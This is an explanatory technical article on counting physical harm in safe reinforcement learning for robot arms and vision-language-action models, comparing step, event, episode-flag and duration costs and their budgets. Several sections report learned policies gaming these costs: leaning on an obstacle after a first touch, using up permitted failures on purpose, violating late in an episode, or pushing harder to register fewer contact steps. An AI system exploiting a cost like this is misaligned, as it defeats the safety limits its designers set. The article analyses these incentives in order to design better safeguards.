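# Counting physical harm in robot learning: by control step, collision event, episode or contact time

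## Safety costs, control steps, episodes and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A policy, usually a neural network, picks actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which rises when the robot does something its designers want to avoid, such as hitting a glass. The designers also set a budget, which limits how much cost the policy may accumulate. Researchers now use such budgets to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions, as in *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

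A budget of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what one unit of cost represents. One unit could be a twentieth of a second of contact, a full second of contact, a whole collision or a whole attempt at the task.

### Control steps and simulation steps

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a mug standing behind a glass. An episode is one attempt, from the reset of the scene to success, failure or the time limit. The policy reads its cameras 20 times a second and each time commands a small motion. A control step is one such decision, together with the interval until the next. At a control frequency of $f$ it lasts $\Delta t = 1/f$, so 50 milliseconds at 20 Hz.

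In simulation, the physics engine usually updates several times per control step, and each update is called a simulation step. In robosuite, a simulation framework for robot arms, the policy might act at 20 or 30 Hz while the software runs several rounds of low-level control and physics for each action. The default simulation step there is 2 ms, according to *SAIL* (2025), a study of running robot policies faster than their training demonstrations. At 20 Hz, that makes 25 simulation steps per control step. *SILO* (2026), a system for routing cables, has only four, with a simulation step of 1/240 s and a control step of 1/60 s. On the real arm, the same project ran its policies at 10 Hz, so a "step" in these examples can mean anything from 2 ms to 100 ms.

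Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) predict a batch of actions (an "action chunk") each time the network runs, but the safety cost can still be recorded for each control step within the chunk. In *OA-WAM* (2026), one query of the model covers 16 actions at 20 Hz on one simulated benchmark and 4 actions at 5 Hz on another, or 800 ms in both cases. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA inside a learned video model of the world, uses chunks of eight control steps and predicts a separate contact probability for each step.

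Let $c_t = 1$ if the arm touches the glass at any moment during control step $t$, and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. This cost doesn't record how long the touch lasts, so a 10 ms touch and a 50 ms touch within a single control step both give $c_t = 1$.

### The constrained problem and its budget

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds a cost function and a limit $d$. Its simplest form appears in Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the Safety Gym benchmark and its common convention of a 0-or-1 cost at every timestep:

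$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The sum of $c_t$ is the cumulative cost of one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, which differ because the scene and often the policy's actions are partly random. Safety Gym supplies cost functions but not the limit $d$, which Ray and colleagues leave to the human designer.

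A budget $d$ lets the designer specify the wanted level of safety directly. The designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every touch, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty gives that level. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. The budget is attractive because $d$ has a meaning outside the algorithm, though only someone who knows its unit can interpret it.

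Algorithms commonly enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ on the cost. They train the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of episodes they update the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost per episode in the batch and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. While the average cost exceeds $d$ the penalty keeps growing, and once the average drops below $d$ the penalty shrinks again.

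The update works the same way whatever the cost measures, so $d$ has the same unit as $c_t$. Multiplying every $c_t$ by ten without changing $d$ makes the budget ten times stricter. *SafeDojo* uses the same update rule with $d = 0.2$, but its cost for an episode is the mean predicted contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps, a number between 0 and 1. One can't convert that 0.2 into contact steps, to compare it with a limit of 5, without knowing the rest of the episode.

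Discounting also changes the unit. Many formulations multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a touch at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as a touch at the start, and an endless episode of unbroken contact has a total cost of at most 100. With $\gamma = 1$, as in the formula from Safety Gym, a limit on summed 0-or-1 costs is a number of steps.

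The budget limits the average number of steps per episode, though. If $d = 5$ contact steps, a policy can meet it by touching the glass for five steps in every episode, or by touching it for 100 steps (five seconds) in five episodes out of 100 and not at all in the rest. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which deals with agents that aren't robots, makes the same criticism of expected-cost constraints, that they don't directly express whether each request stayed within its budget.

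Ray and colleagues mention three stricter constraints. A chance constraint, $P(\sum_t c_t \ge C) \le d$, limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches $C$. Another limits the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk), and a third sets a separate limit for each state.

Another approach keeps the average but watches the spending inside each episode. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, a method for robotic hands, track a residual budget

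$$b_t = d - \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \gamma^j c_j$$

With $d = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, three steps of contact leave a remaining budget of 2. During the guided part of an episode, the method compares this budget with the estimated future cost of two candidate actions, one from a policy trained on old data and one from the policy now learning. If both estimates exceed the budget, it takes the action with the lower estimate and the episode continues. An individual episode can therefore still exceed its budget, which makes $b_t$ negative.

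### Four ways to count one contact record

Suppose the arm reaches past the glass and the contact signal over 16 control steps at 20 Hz, 0.8 seconds in all, reads

0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

The forearm pushes the glass for four steps, the glass slides free for one, and the arm touches it again for two. For simplicity, let these 16 steps be the whole episode, with $T = 16$ and $c_0 = 0$.

| What one counts | Formula | Result |
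| --- | --- | --- |
| Control steps in contact | $N_{\text{step}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$ | 6 steps |
| Collision events | $N_{\text{event}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,(1 - c_{t-1})$ | 2 events |
| Episode flag | $F = \max_t c_t$ | 1 (yes) |
| Contact duration | $D = \Delta t \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$ | 0.30 s |

Counting **control steps in contact** adds up the per-step cost of the CMDP above. A longer touch adds more to the total, and two short touches add as much as one touch of their combined length.

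A **collision event** is an unbroken run of contact steps, however long. The product $c_t(1 - c_{t-1})$ equals 1 only where contact begins, so its sum over steps counts the events. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, use this definition for robots that navigate by spoken-style instructions such as "go downstairs, turn left". They distinguish collision events from single steps with contact, which they call collision steps, to separate isolated contact from repeated attempts to push through the same obstacle.

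It can be hard to decide when a contact has ended. The arm may have hit the glass twice, or once with a short bounce. A merge gap settles this by setting a contact-free interval below which two contacts count as one event. The break in the record lasts 50 ms, so a merge gap of 100 ms gives one event and no merge gap gives two. The definition in Pham and colleagues has no merge gap, and in their simulator only a forward move can register a collision. A robot that presses against a wall, turns a little and presses again therefore produces two events, even if a person watching would count only one.

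Some formulas combine event counts with timesteps. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the collision rate as the number of collision events in an episode divided by its number of timesteps, averaged over episodes. For the record above, that gives 2/16, or 12.5%. Dividing contact steps by timesteps gives 6/16, or 37.5%, which could also be called a "collision rate".

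An **episode flag** marks whether an episode contains any violation. Li and colleagues call its average over episodes the safety violation rate. Pham and colleagues apply the flag only to successful episodes, and call an episode a "dirty success" if it reaches the goal with at least one collision step on the way.

The average of a yes-or-no flag is a probability, so in a CMDP the constraint $\mathbb{E}[F] \le d$ is the chance constraint from above with $C = 1$. A budget of 0.05 then allows contact in at most one episode in twenty, on average. This addresses much of the complaint about averages, because many clean episodes can no longer mask a few terrible ones. However, the flag counts a terrible episode the same as one with a single brief touch.

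**Contact duration.** Multiplying the number of contact steps by the length of a control step gives contact time in seconds. The result is a bit too high if $c_t$ records any touch during the step, because a 10 ms touch in a 50 ms step counts as 50 ms. If the simulator logs contact at every physics update, multiplying the number of simulation steps in contact by their length is more accurate.

On physical equipment, one can time contact without counting a policy's steps. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) excluded the first 30 seconds of each trial and reported the percentage of the remaining 300 seconds spent in violating contact, as well as the length of the longest continuous violation. The second figure is useful because 1% of the time, or three seconds, could be one long press or hundreds of grazes. In the record with the glass,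 the two figures would be 37.5% and 0.2 seconds.

Anyone with the full record of $c_t$ and the value of $\Delta t$ can compute all of these measures, but the measures aren't enough to reconstruct the record. A count of two events, for example, could mean two 50 ms taps or two ten-second presses.

### Why the choice of count matters

Training pushes down whatever the cost function counts. Suppose the arm is already touching the glass, and consider what one more step of contact costs. With a per-step cost it costs 1, and with a duration cost 0.05 seconds, so the policy has a reason to pull away quickly. With an event cost it costs nothing. Letting go and touching the glass again would cost another event, so if anything the policy has a reason to keep leaning. With an episode flag, nothing the arm does to the glass after the first touch costs anything until the next episode. (This is only what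 the costs reward. A trained policy may still pull away, for instance because leaning on the glass keeps it from reaching the mug.)

The cost function of a CMDP, as Yu and colleagues write it, takes the current state and action and returns a number, so a per-step contact cost fits it directly. An event cost also depends on whether the arm was in contact one step earlier, and a cost applied only at the first touch of an episode depends on whether any touch has happened before. The designer has to add that information to the state, or the algorithm can't distinguish a first touch from a continued one when it estimates future cost. This takes only one extra bit in each case, or a short timer for a merge gap, but the per-step cost needs nothing extra, which is probably part of why it became the default.

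*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of VLAs, points out that a lower cost can come from a safer path or from an episode that ended before the robot reached its goal, so it reports cost together with task success and episode length. An arm that freezes before it gets near the glass, for example, records zero harm on all four counts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, adds that a policy with a low total cost may still make brief hazardous contacts. It calls for benchmarks to also report contact forces, time spent in contact outside safe margins and time exposed to hazards.

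Even a paper that reports several counts needs careful reading. *SafeDojo* gives the percentage of episodes without any collision, which is 100% minus the percentage flagged for one, and the average number of "in-contact simulation steps" per episode. The 0.30 seconds of contact with the glass would count as 150 steps if that phrase means 2 ms physics updates, but only 6 if it means control steps at 20 Hz.

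## What the same budget permits under each way of counting

In this example, three policies control the arm that reaches past the glass, and each runs for 100 episodes. An episode lasts 20 seconds at 10 Hz, which makes 200 control steps. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that every contact starts and ends on a step boundary.

- Policy A leans on the glass once, for 4 seconds, in each of 10 episodes.
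- Policy B brushes it twice, for 0.1 seconds each time, in each of 50 episodes.
- Policy C rattles against it thirty times, for 0.2 seconds each time, in each of 5 episodes.

In the remaining episodes the policies touch nothing. The averages over all 100 episodes are:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control steps in contact | 4.0 | **1.0** | 3.0 |
| Collision events | **0.10** | 1.0 | 1.5 |
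| Episodes flagged | 10% | 50% | **5%** |
| Contact duration | 0.40 s | **0.10 s** | 0.30 s |

Policy B is best by control steps, policy A by collision events, and policy C by episode flags. Ranking by contact time gives the same order as ranking by control steps, because contact time here is the step count times 0.1 seconds. The two rankings match as long as all three policies run at the same control frequency.

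Which policy is safest depends on how the glass can be harmed. If new impacts chip it, A looks best. If it slides towards the edge of the table for as long as the arm presses on it, B looks best. If the glass is sterile and a single touch spoils it, C spoils five glasses, compared with fifty for B.

Suppose all three policies have a budget of $d = 1$. If the budget limits contact steps, only B meets it, and B uses all of it. If it limits events, A and B meet it. If it limits seconds of contact, all three meet it and use less than half of it. If it limits the episode flag, every possible policy meets it, because a probability can't exceed 1.

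The event count also depends on the merge gap. If the contacts in each of C's bursts come 0.4 seconds apart, a merge gap of 0.5 seconds turns a burst of thirty contacts into one event. C then drops from 1.5 events per episode to 0.05, the lowest rate of the three.

### What a step budget implies about events and episodes

On any single contact record the counts obey a fixed order:

$$F \le N_{\text{event}} \le N_{\text{step}}$$

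If the episode has no contact, all three are 0. If it has some, look at the first step in contact. The step before it was clean, so an event starts there, and $N_{\text{event}}$ is at least 1, which is the most $F$ can be. Every event contains at least one contact step (formally, $c_t(1-c_{t-1}) \le c_t$), so there can't be more events than steps. Averaging over episodes preserves the order, and the average of $F$ is the probability that an episode contains a violation:

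$$P(\text{flag}) \le \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{event}}] \le \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{step}}]$$

Control theorists have long used the outer inequality, a form of Boole's inequality. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the probability of any violation is hard to solve for directly, so researchers often replace it with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

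A budget of 0.05 contact steps per episode ensures that at most 5% of episodes contain contact, but a budget of 1 or more doesn't limit that share. With $d = 25$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy can stay within budget by touching the glass for 25 steps in every episode or for all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes.

The bound is also loose. The average number of contact steps per episode equals the flag rate times the average number of contact steps in a flagged episode, so the bound exceeds the flag rate by that second factor, which is 40 for A, 2 for B and 60 for C. If a designer wants at most 5% of episodes flagged and enforces this with a budget of 0.05 contact steps per episode, C meets the requirement but averages 60 times the budget.

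Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, measured how much this looseness raises the running cost for a simulated vehicle that random disturbances push off course, in a setting where the lowest-cost positions were off limits. With 60% of runs required to stay safe throughout, the method based on Boole's inequality gave a policy with a running cost of 5822, compared with 4122 for their exact method, which constrains the flag itself. The difference shrinks towards zero as the required safety approaches 100%, provided that level is attainable, so it matters less for a designer who wants very few flagged episodes.

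*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, uses the same bound in a different form. With a tolerated violation probability $\delta$ and $T+1$ states per episode, each unsafe state adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to a total, each safe state subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The expected number of unsafe states per episode is therefore at most $\delta$. The paper proves that this condition is sufficient for the probabilistic constraint but not equivalent to it, and that discounting introduces a gap of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise derives bounds that favour constraining the probability directly, which gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

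The counts agree when the budget is zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an episode's summed cost is zero exactly when no state violates the requirement. Setting $d = 0$ would therefore avoid the choice of unit, but it can make training difficult. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with a threshold near zero, the policy often either stops improving or keeps a cost above the threshold, because such a limit is very easy to break over thousands of steps and it is hard to work out which actions caused the violation. A designer who picks a positive budget for this reason also has to pick a count.

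### Turning each count into a cost

Most of these algorithms want a cost at every step. Here is a short contact record with three costs one can derive from it:

| Control step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-step cost $c_t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Event cost $c_t(1-c_{t-1})$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flag cost $\psi_t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

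The extra bit that the event cost needs in the state is the previous contact value $c_{t-1}$. For the flag cost it is a latch, which changes once and never changes back. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, write it with two variables. In the notation used here, with $\xi_0 = 1$ for an episode that starts clean, they are

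$$\xi_t = \xi_{t-1}(1 - c_t), \qquad \psi_t = \xi_{t-1} - \xi_t$$

The latch $\xi_t$ is 1 until the first contact and 0 from then on. Its drop $\psi_t$ is 1 at the first contact step and 0 at every other step. The drops add up to $1 - \xi_T$, which is the episode flag, so the expected sum of $\psi_t$ is the probability of any violation. Adding the latch to the state as one extra bit makes a limit on this probability an ordinary CMDP constraint, without storing the whole history.

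The policy should also take this bit as input. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues show that the best policy under a flag constraint may act differently depending on whether harm has already occurred in the episode. It may also require choosing at random between two fixed policies at the start of each episode, so that the probability of harm exactly equals the permitted level.

If the flag cost were discounted, a policy could meet its flag budget by touching the glass late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a first touch at step 200 would count as 0.13 instead of 1. Cordiano and colleagues discount the running cost but not the flag cost.

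A merge gap of $m$ steps requires a timer $g_t$ that counts the steps without contact since the last contact. Its initial value is at least $m$. The cost is $c_t$ if $g_{t-1} \ge m$ and 0 otherwise. With $m = 1$, this is the plain event cost.

Another timer makes the cost of each step grow as a contact continues. The timer $u_t = c_t(u_{t-1} + 1)$ is the length of the current contact so far, and the cost at each step is $u_t$. A contact of $n$ steps then adds $n(n+1)/2$ to the total. Policy A's 40-step lean adds 820, a two-step contact adds 3 and a one-step contact adds 1. The average cost per episode becomes 82 for A, 1.0 for B and 4.5 for C.

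If the cost measures force, the budget can apply to the highest force in each episode. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only increases above it. For forces of 5, 20, 10 and 30 newtons, it counts 5, 15, 0 and 10, which add up to the maximum, 30. With a 0-or-1 contact cost, the total equals the episode flag, which is 1 if the episode had any contact and 0 otherwise.

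### What each cost rewards

Suppose the algorithm's weight on the cost has settled at $\lambda$, and staying in contact for one more step would give the arm $r$ more reward than pulling away. With a per-step cost, staying is better only if $r > \lambda$. With an event cost, or with a flag cost after the first violation, staying is better whenever $r > 0$. An event cost can even make staying better when it slightly reduces reward, if the arm will have to touch the glass again later.

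#### Events: long contacts

An event budget therefore favours behaviour like A's. A simple response is to add a second budget, since a CMDP, as Ray and colleagues define it, can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Together, limits of 0.5 events and 2 contact steps per episode rule out all three policies.

The designer could instead use the cost that grows with duration, but on its own this cost lets an arm keep resetting the timer by letting go for one step after every two steps of contact. Forty contact steps then have a total cost of 60 instead of 820. Resetting the timer only after a full merge gap would prevent this. Adding a merge gap to a plain event cost has the opposite effect, because the arm can tap the glass any number of times within a single event if it never stays away long enough to start a new one.

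#### Flags: nothing left to lose

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues showed that a flag cost permits further violations after the first. Their simulated vehicle had to stay close to a target point and out of a restricted area. They computed one policy with a single penalty per unsafe run and another with a penalty per unsafe step, and tuned both to keep 90% of runs safe. Once inside the restricted area, the single-penalty policy kept crossing it, while the per-step policy left as fast as it could. The single-penalty policy had the lower running cost, 7260 against 7580, so it was the better policy by the flag's standard. Both were near-optimal solutions on a grid, so more training wouldn't have removed the behaviour.

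A flag budget can also give a robot an incentive to use up its permitted failures. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely in 60% of runs while moving as little as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot often stayed near the start in the runs it was allowed to fail. In the simplest environment, the failed runs had an average movement cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for the successful ones. A run also counted as unsafe if the robot didn't arrive in time, so these failures were mostly not collisions. An arm that earns more reward by going straight through the glass has a similar incentive to use up its permitted 5%.

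The proposed remedy is to optimise the cost of safe runs only, because the battery a drone saves by crashing doesn't matter. The robot then failed mostly while attempting risky routes. In an environment with a narrow shortcut, the average cost of successful runs fell from 16.23 to 14.31. The remedy removes the reward for failing on purpose, but it doesn't require the robot to take any care after a failure.

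One could also end the episode at the first violation, as *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes. The robot then loses all later reward. The paper argues that the robot doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation because an ideal policy never commits one. But a real arm that has just hit a glass still has to act, and this training gives it no practice at that. *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024), which presents a method for legged robots, argues that ending the episode at any violation can be overly conservative and that the robot never learns to recover.

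Cutting off the reward without ending the episode has a similar weakness. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), a safety violation fixes the reward at zero or a negative constant for the rest of the episode. That discourages the first violation, but every later action earns the same reward, whether or not it is careful. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly notes that if the reward is multiplied by zero after a violation, two violations are penalized no more than one.

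*CaT* makes termination after a violation probabilistic instead of guaranteed, with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. In training, a light touch might carry a 5% chance of losing all future reward and a heavy one 50%. A second touch carries a further chance, so avoiding contact still matters after the first. The designer sets the maximum probability for each constraint, but this maximum isn't a budget and doesn't determine what share of episodes will contain contact.

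#### Steps: short, hard blows

A per-step cost rewards pulling away, which is an advantage over the other two, but it also rewards pushing faster. Pushing an obstacle aside over a distance $L$ at speed $v$ takes $L/(v\,\Delta t)$ contact steps. For 10 centimetres at 10 Hz, that is ten steps at 0.1 m/s and one step at 1 m/s. At the higher speed, the arm incurs a tenth of the cost while carrying a hundred times the kinetic energy.

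A designer can include severity in the cost, for instance by measuring force instead of just contact, or can limit peak force separately. Zhao and colleagues limit the peak through a running maximum, but after one 30-newton blow, further blows of up to 30 newtons add nothing to the cost. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which trains a robot to catch tumbling objects, adopts the graded terminations of *CaT*. It penalises a hard impact when it happens, and good behaviour elsewhere in the episode can't make up for it. However, it scales severity relative to the largest recent violations anywhere in the task, so violent impacts in one phase make the same contact count for less in another.

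A per-step penalty also punishes violations less when they begin near the end of an episode. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues found this in a fishing model, where the aim was to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above a minimum with 75% probability. The policy with a per-step penalty fished lightly until late, then crashed the stock because few steps remained to be penalized. For the arm, a contact that begins in the last second adds at most 10 steps to the count, even if the arm would have gone on leaning for a minute. Letting the simulation run on after the task ends, or adding a penalty for finishing in contact, would remove this advantage for late contacts.

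Step costs can favour the policy that violates more often. In an example from the same study, one policy has a 10% chance of an early violation that lasts three steps, and another has a 20% chance of a one-step violation at the very end. Their expected step costs are 0.3 and 0.2, so if they do equally well at the task, the second scores better at every positive $\lambda$. The second may be the right choice if the duration of a violation matters physically, but otherwise favouring it is a mistake.

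### Chance constraints and step-wise constraints

So far the budget has limited an expected sum. A chance constraint instead limits how often an episode's total exceeds a threshold, and the flag constraint is its strictest case. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) handles chance constraints by adding information to the state, and uses the same framework to limit the expected excess over the threshold.

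A exceeds a threshold of 10 contact steps in 10% of episodes, C in 5% and B never, although B had by far the worst flag rate. The expected excess per episode is 3.0 steps for A, 2.5 for C and 0 for B. A threshold above zero makes sense if brief touches are harmless, but the designer then has to justify two numbers instead of one.

Step-wise constraints work differently, because safe steps can't pay for unsafe ones. To see the difference, read a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps as an allowance of 0.025 per step. Every clean step leaves its allowance unspent, and 39 clean steps save enough for one step of contact. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, rule out this saving by summing only the positive excesses over a threshold $\tau$:

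$$\sum_t \max(0,\; c_t - \tau)$$

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give the example of a cost that alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ over 100 episodes, where any positive cost is a violation. The costs sum to 0, although half the episodes violate the constraint. Similarly, contact-force readings of 2, 2, 2 and 34 newtons average 10, so they satisfy an average limit of 10 newtons, but the last reading exceeds a step-wise limit of 10 newtons by 24.

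With a 0-or-1 contact cost, every contact step has an excess of $1 - \tau$ and every clean step has none. The sum is therefore the number of contact steps times a constant, and A, B and C rank as they did under step counting. The target is different, however, because Xiong and colleagues accept only policies that never reach an unsafe state, and none of the three qualifies.

A step-wise limit can still permit contact in many episodes if it applies to an average. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, compare the mean cost of each action with the threshold. If contact is partly random, a threshold of 0.001 permits a 0.1% risk of contact at every step. If the risks are independent, this allows contact in about 18% of 200-step episodes. By Boole's inequality, a risk of at most 0.025% per step would keep the share of flagged episodes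 at or below 5%.

Avoiding unsafe steps also requires planning ahead, because an arm moving at full speed two centimetres from the glass may be unable to avoid contact. The methods in both step-wise papers therefore work backwards from the end of the episode. They keep an action only if it is safe and every state it can lead to has a safe continuation. Zuo and colleagues call what remains the safe subgraph.

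None of this guarantees zero contact during training, since the algorithm starts without information about which states are unsafe. Xiong and colleagues prove that the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin, as with 0-or-1 contact, the total stops growing with training time, apart from logarithmic factors. But these bounds grow with the number of distinct states, so they are of little direct use for a policy that takes camera images as input. Wei and colleagues extend the approach to very large state spaces, but they assume that every state has at least one safe action, and the fast arm next to the glass has none.

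## How control frequency and episode length change the numbers

A robot arm that leans on glass for half a second is in contact for 5 control steps at 10 Hz, 25 at 50 Hz and 120 at 240 Hz. A contact of duration $\tau$ lasts $\tau f$ steps at control frequency $f$, so the harm counted by control step grows in proportion to the frequency, even though the physical contact is the same.

Policies A, B and C from the previous section (long leans, frequent brushes, rare rattling) averaged 4, 1 and 3 contact steps per episode at 10 Hz, so all three met a budget of 4. Recording the same motions at 50 Hz gives 20, 5 and 15 contact steps, and none of the policies meets the budget. Their collision events, flagged episodes and seconds of contact do not change.

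Multiplying the budget by five restores its old meaning, but other settings need converting too, and they don't all scale the same way. A merge gap of 5 steps lasts 0.5 seconds at 10 Hz and 0.1 seconds at 50 Hz. If C's contacts come 0.4 seconds apart, the shorter gap alone raises C's count from 0.05 events per episode to 1.5. The cost that grows as a contact continues, $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ steps, rises roughly with the square of the frequency, so the cost of one of A's four-second leans is 820 at 10 Hz and 20,100 at 50 Hz. The number of events per timestep, which is the collision rate in the survey by Li and colleagues, decreases as the frequency rises. A's rate falls from 0.05% to 0.01% because there are five times as many steps and no more collisions.

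A fixed penalty per contact step also becomes five times as large per second of contact. If the robot earns reward at every step, the reward grows by the same factor and the balance between them doesn't change, but if it earns a single reward for picking up the mug, the penalty becomes five times as large relative to that reward. A Lagrange multiplier automatically adjusts the penalty's weight to meet the budget, so it can't correct a budget set in the wrong unit.

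The clocks within a single system can differ by such a factor too. *CoFreeVLA* (2026), a method for keeping two-armed robots from hitting themselves, runs its VLA at 10 Hz and the low-level controller at 30 Hz, so half a second of contact is 5 steps or 15. (The paper avoids the problem by reporting the share of trials with a self-collision.)

### Contacts that fall between readings

Every contact so far has started and ended exactly on a step boundary. Real contacts start and end between steps, so the result depends on how the software reads the contact signal.

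Suppose a system runs at 10 Hz and checks for contact only at the end of each 100 ms step. An impact that lasts 20 ms and comes at a random moment has a 20% chance of being detected, so an episode with no other contact has an 80% chance of being recorded as contact-free. At 50 Hz the checks are 20 ms apart and detect every such impact. Among episodes with a single 20 ms impact, the reported flag rate therefore rises fivefold with no change in what the arm did. The total contact time recorded at 10 Hz is still correct on average, because one impact in five counts as 100 ms and the rest count as zero.

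The rule used for $c_t$ so far marks a control step if any contact occurs within it. This misses only impacts shorter than a simulation step, but it overstates duration. A contact of duration $\tau$ that starts at a random moment touches $\tau/\Delta t + 1$ control steps on average, so the count overstates its duration by an average of one control step. At 10 Hz, the 20 ms impact counts as 120 ms on average.

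Policies with many short contacts suffer most from this. With random starting times, the averages per episode become:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True contact time | 0.40 s | 0.10 s | 0.30 s |
| Marked steps at 10 Hz | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Marked steps at 50 Hz | 20.1 | 6.0 | 16.5 |

C has the highest step total at 10 Hz, and A has the highest at 50 Hz. Multiplying the 10 Hz totals by five is nearly right for A, but the true factors for B and C are 3.0 and 3.7. To work out these factors from the 10 Hz totals, a reader also needs the number of separate contacts.

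The control step also acts as an implicit merge gap. Under the any-contact rule, a break between two contacts appears in the log only if it covers a whole control step. At 10 Hz, a break never appears if it's shorter than 100 ms and always appears if it's longer than 200 ms. If the arm bounces off the glass for 60 ms and hits it again, a 10 Hz log shows one event and a 50 Hz log shows two. With a merge gap of half a second, both logs show one event, though when a break is close to half a second, one log can still merge the contacts while the other counts them separately.

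In simulation, logging every physics update avoids most of this, but on a real arm the sensors limit what can be recorded. *Muninn* (2026), which speeds up planning with diffusion models, counts a run on its physical arm as a violation if, among other conditions, a sustained tracking error triggers an abort. A light tap may not trigger an abort.

Checking for violations too rarely can make slow control look safer than fast control. In *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) give an example with a mass whose position and speed must stay within limits. They computed the set of starting states from which some controller can keep the mass within those limits forever, checking only when the controller acts. The set for a controller acting every 1.5 time units included every state in the set for one acting every 0.5, plus some extra states. But when they applied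 the slow controller's commands from one of those extra states and checked every 0.5 units, the mass broke the limits. They then fixed the checking interval, varied only how long the controller holds each command, and proved that holding commands longer can never enlarge the set of safe states.

Comparing control frequencies requires logging contact at the same fixed rate for all of them. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar precaution for training. They simulate the motion between decisions in finer steps and use the worst safety margin they find.

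### Action chunks as another unit

For VLAs that output actions in chunks, harm could also be counted per model query. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that changes a robot's hardware and set-up while keeping its tasks fixed, tests one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, which runs once every eight actions, or every 400 ms at 20 Hz.

If a policy runs at 20 Hz and outputs actions in chunks of eight, half a second of contact lasts 10 control steps but overlaps only two or three chunks. If the training code treats each chunk as one action and assigns a cost of 1 for any contact in it, the total cost is 2 or 3. If it adds up the cost of every step, the total is 10. If it keeps only the cost of the last step in each chunk, a contact confined to the first seven steps of a chunk is recorded as zero cost.

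*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) gives a consistent way to calculate rewards in a related case, where the robot repeats one action for $k$ steps. The reward for the whole block is the discounted sum over its $k$ steps, and the discount from one block to the next is $\gamma^k$, so the discounted total is the same as at the original control frequency. The same method works for costs and for a chunk of different actions, so the budget can stay the same.

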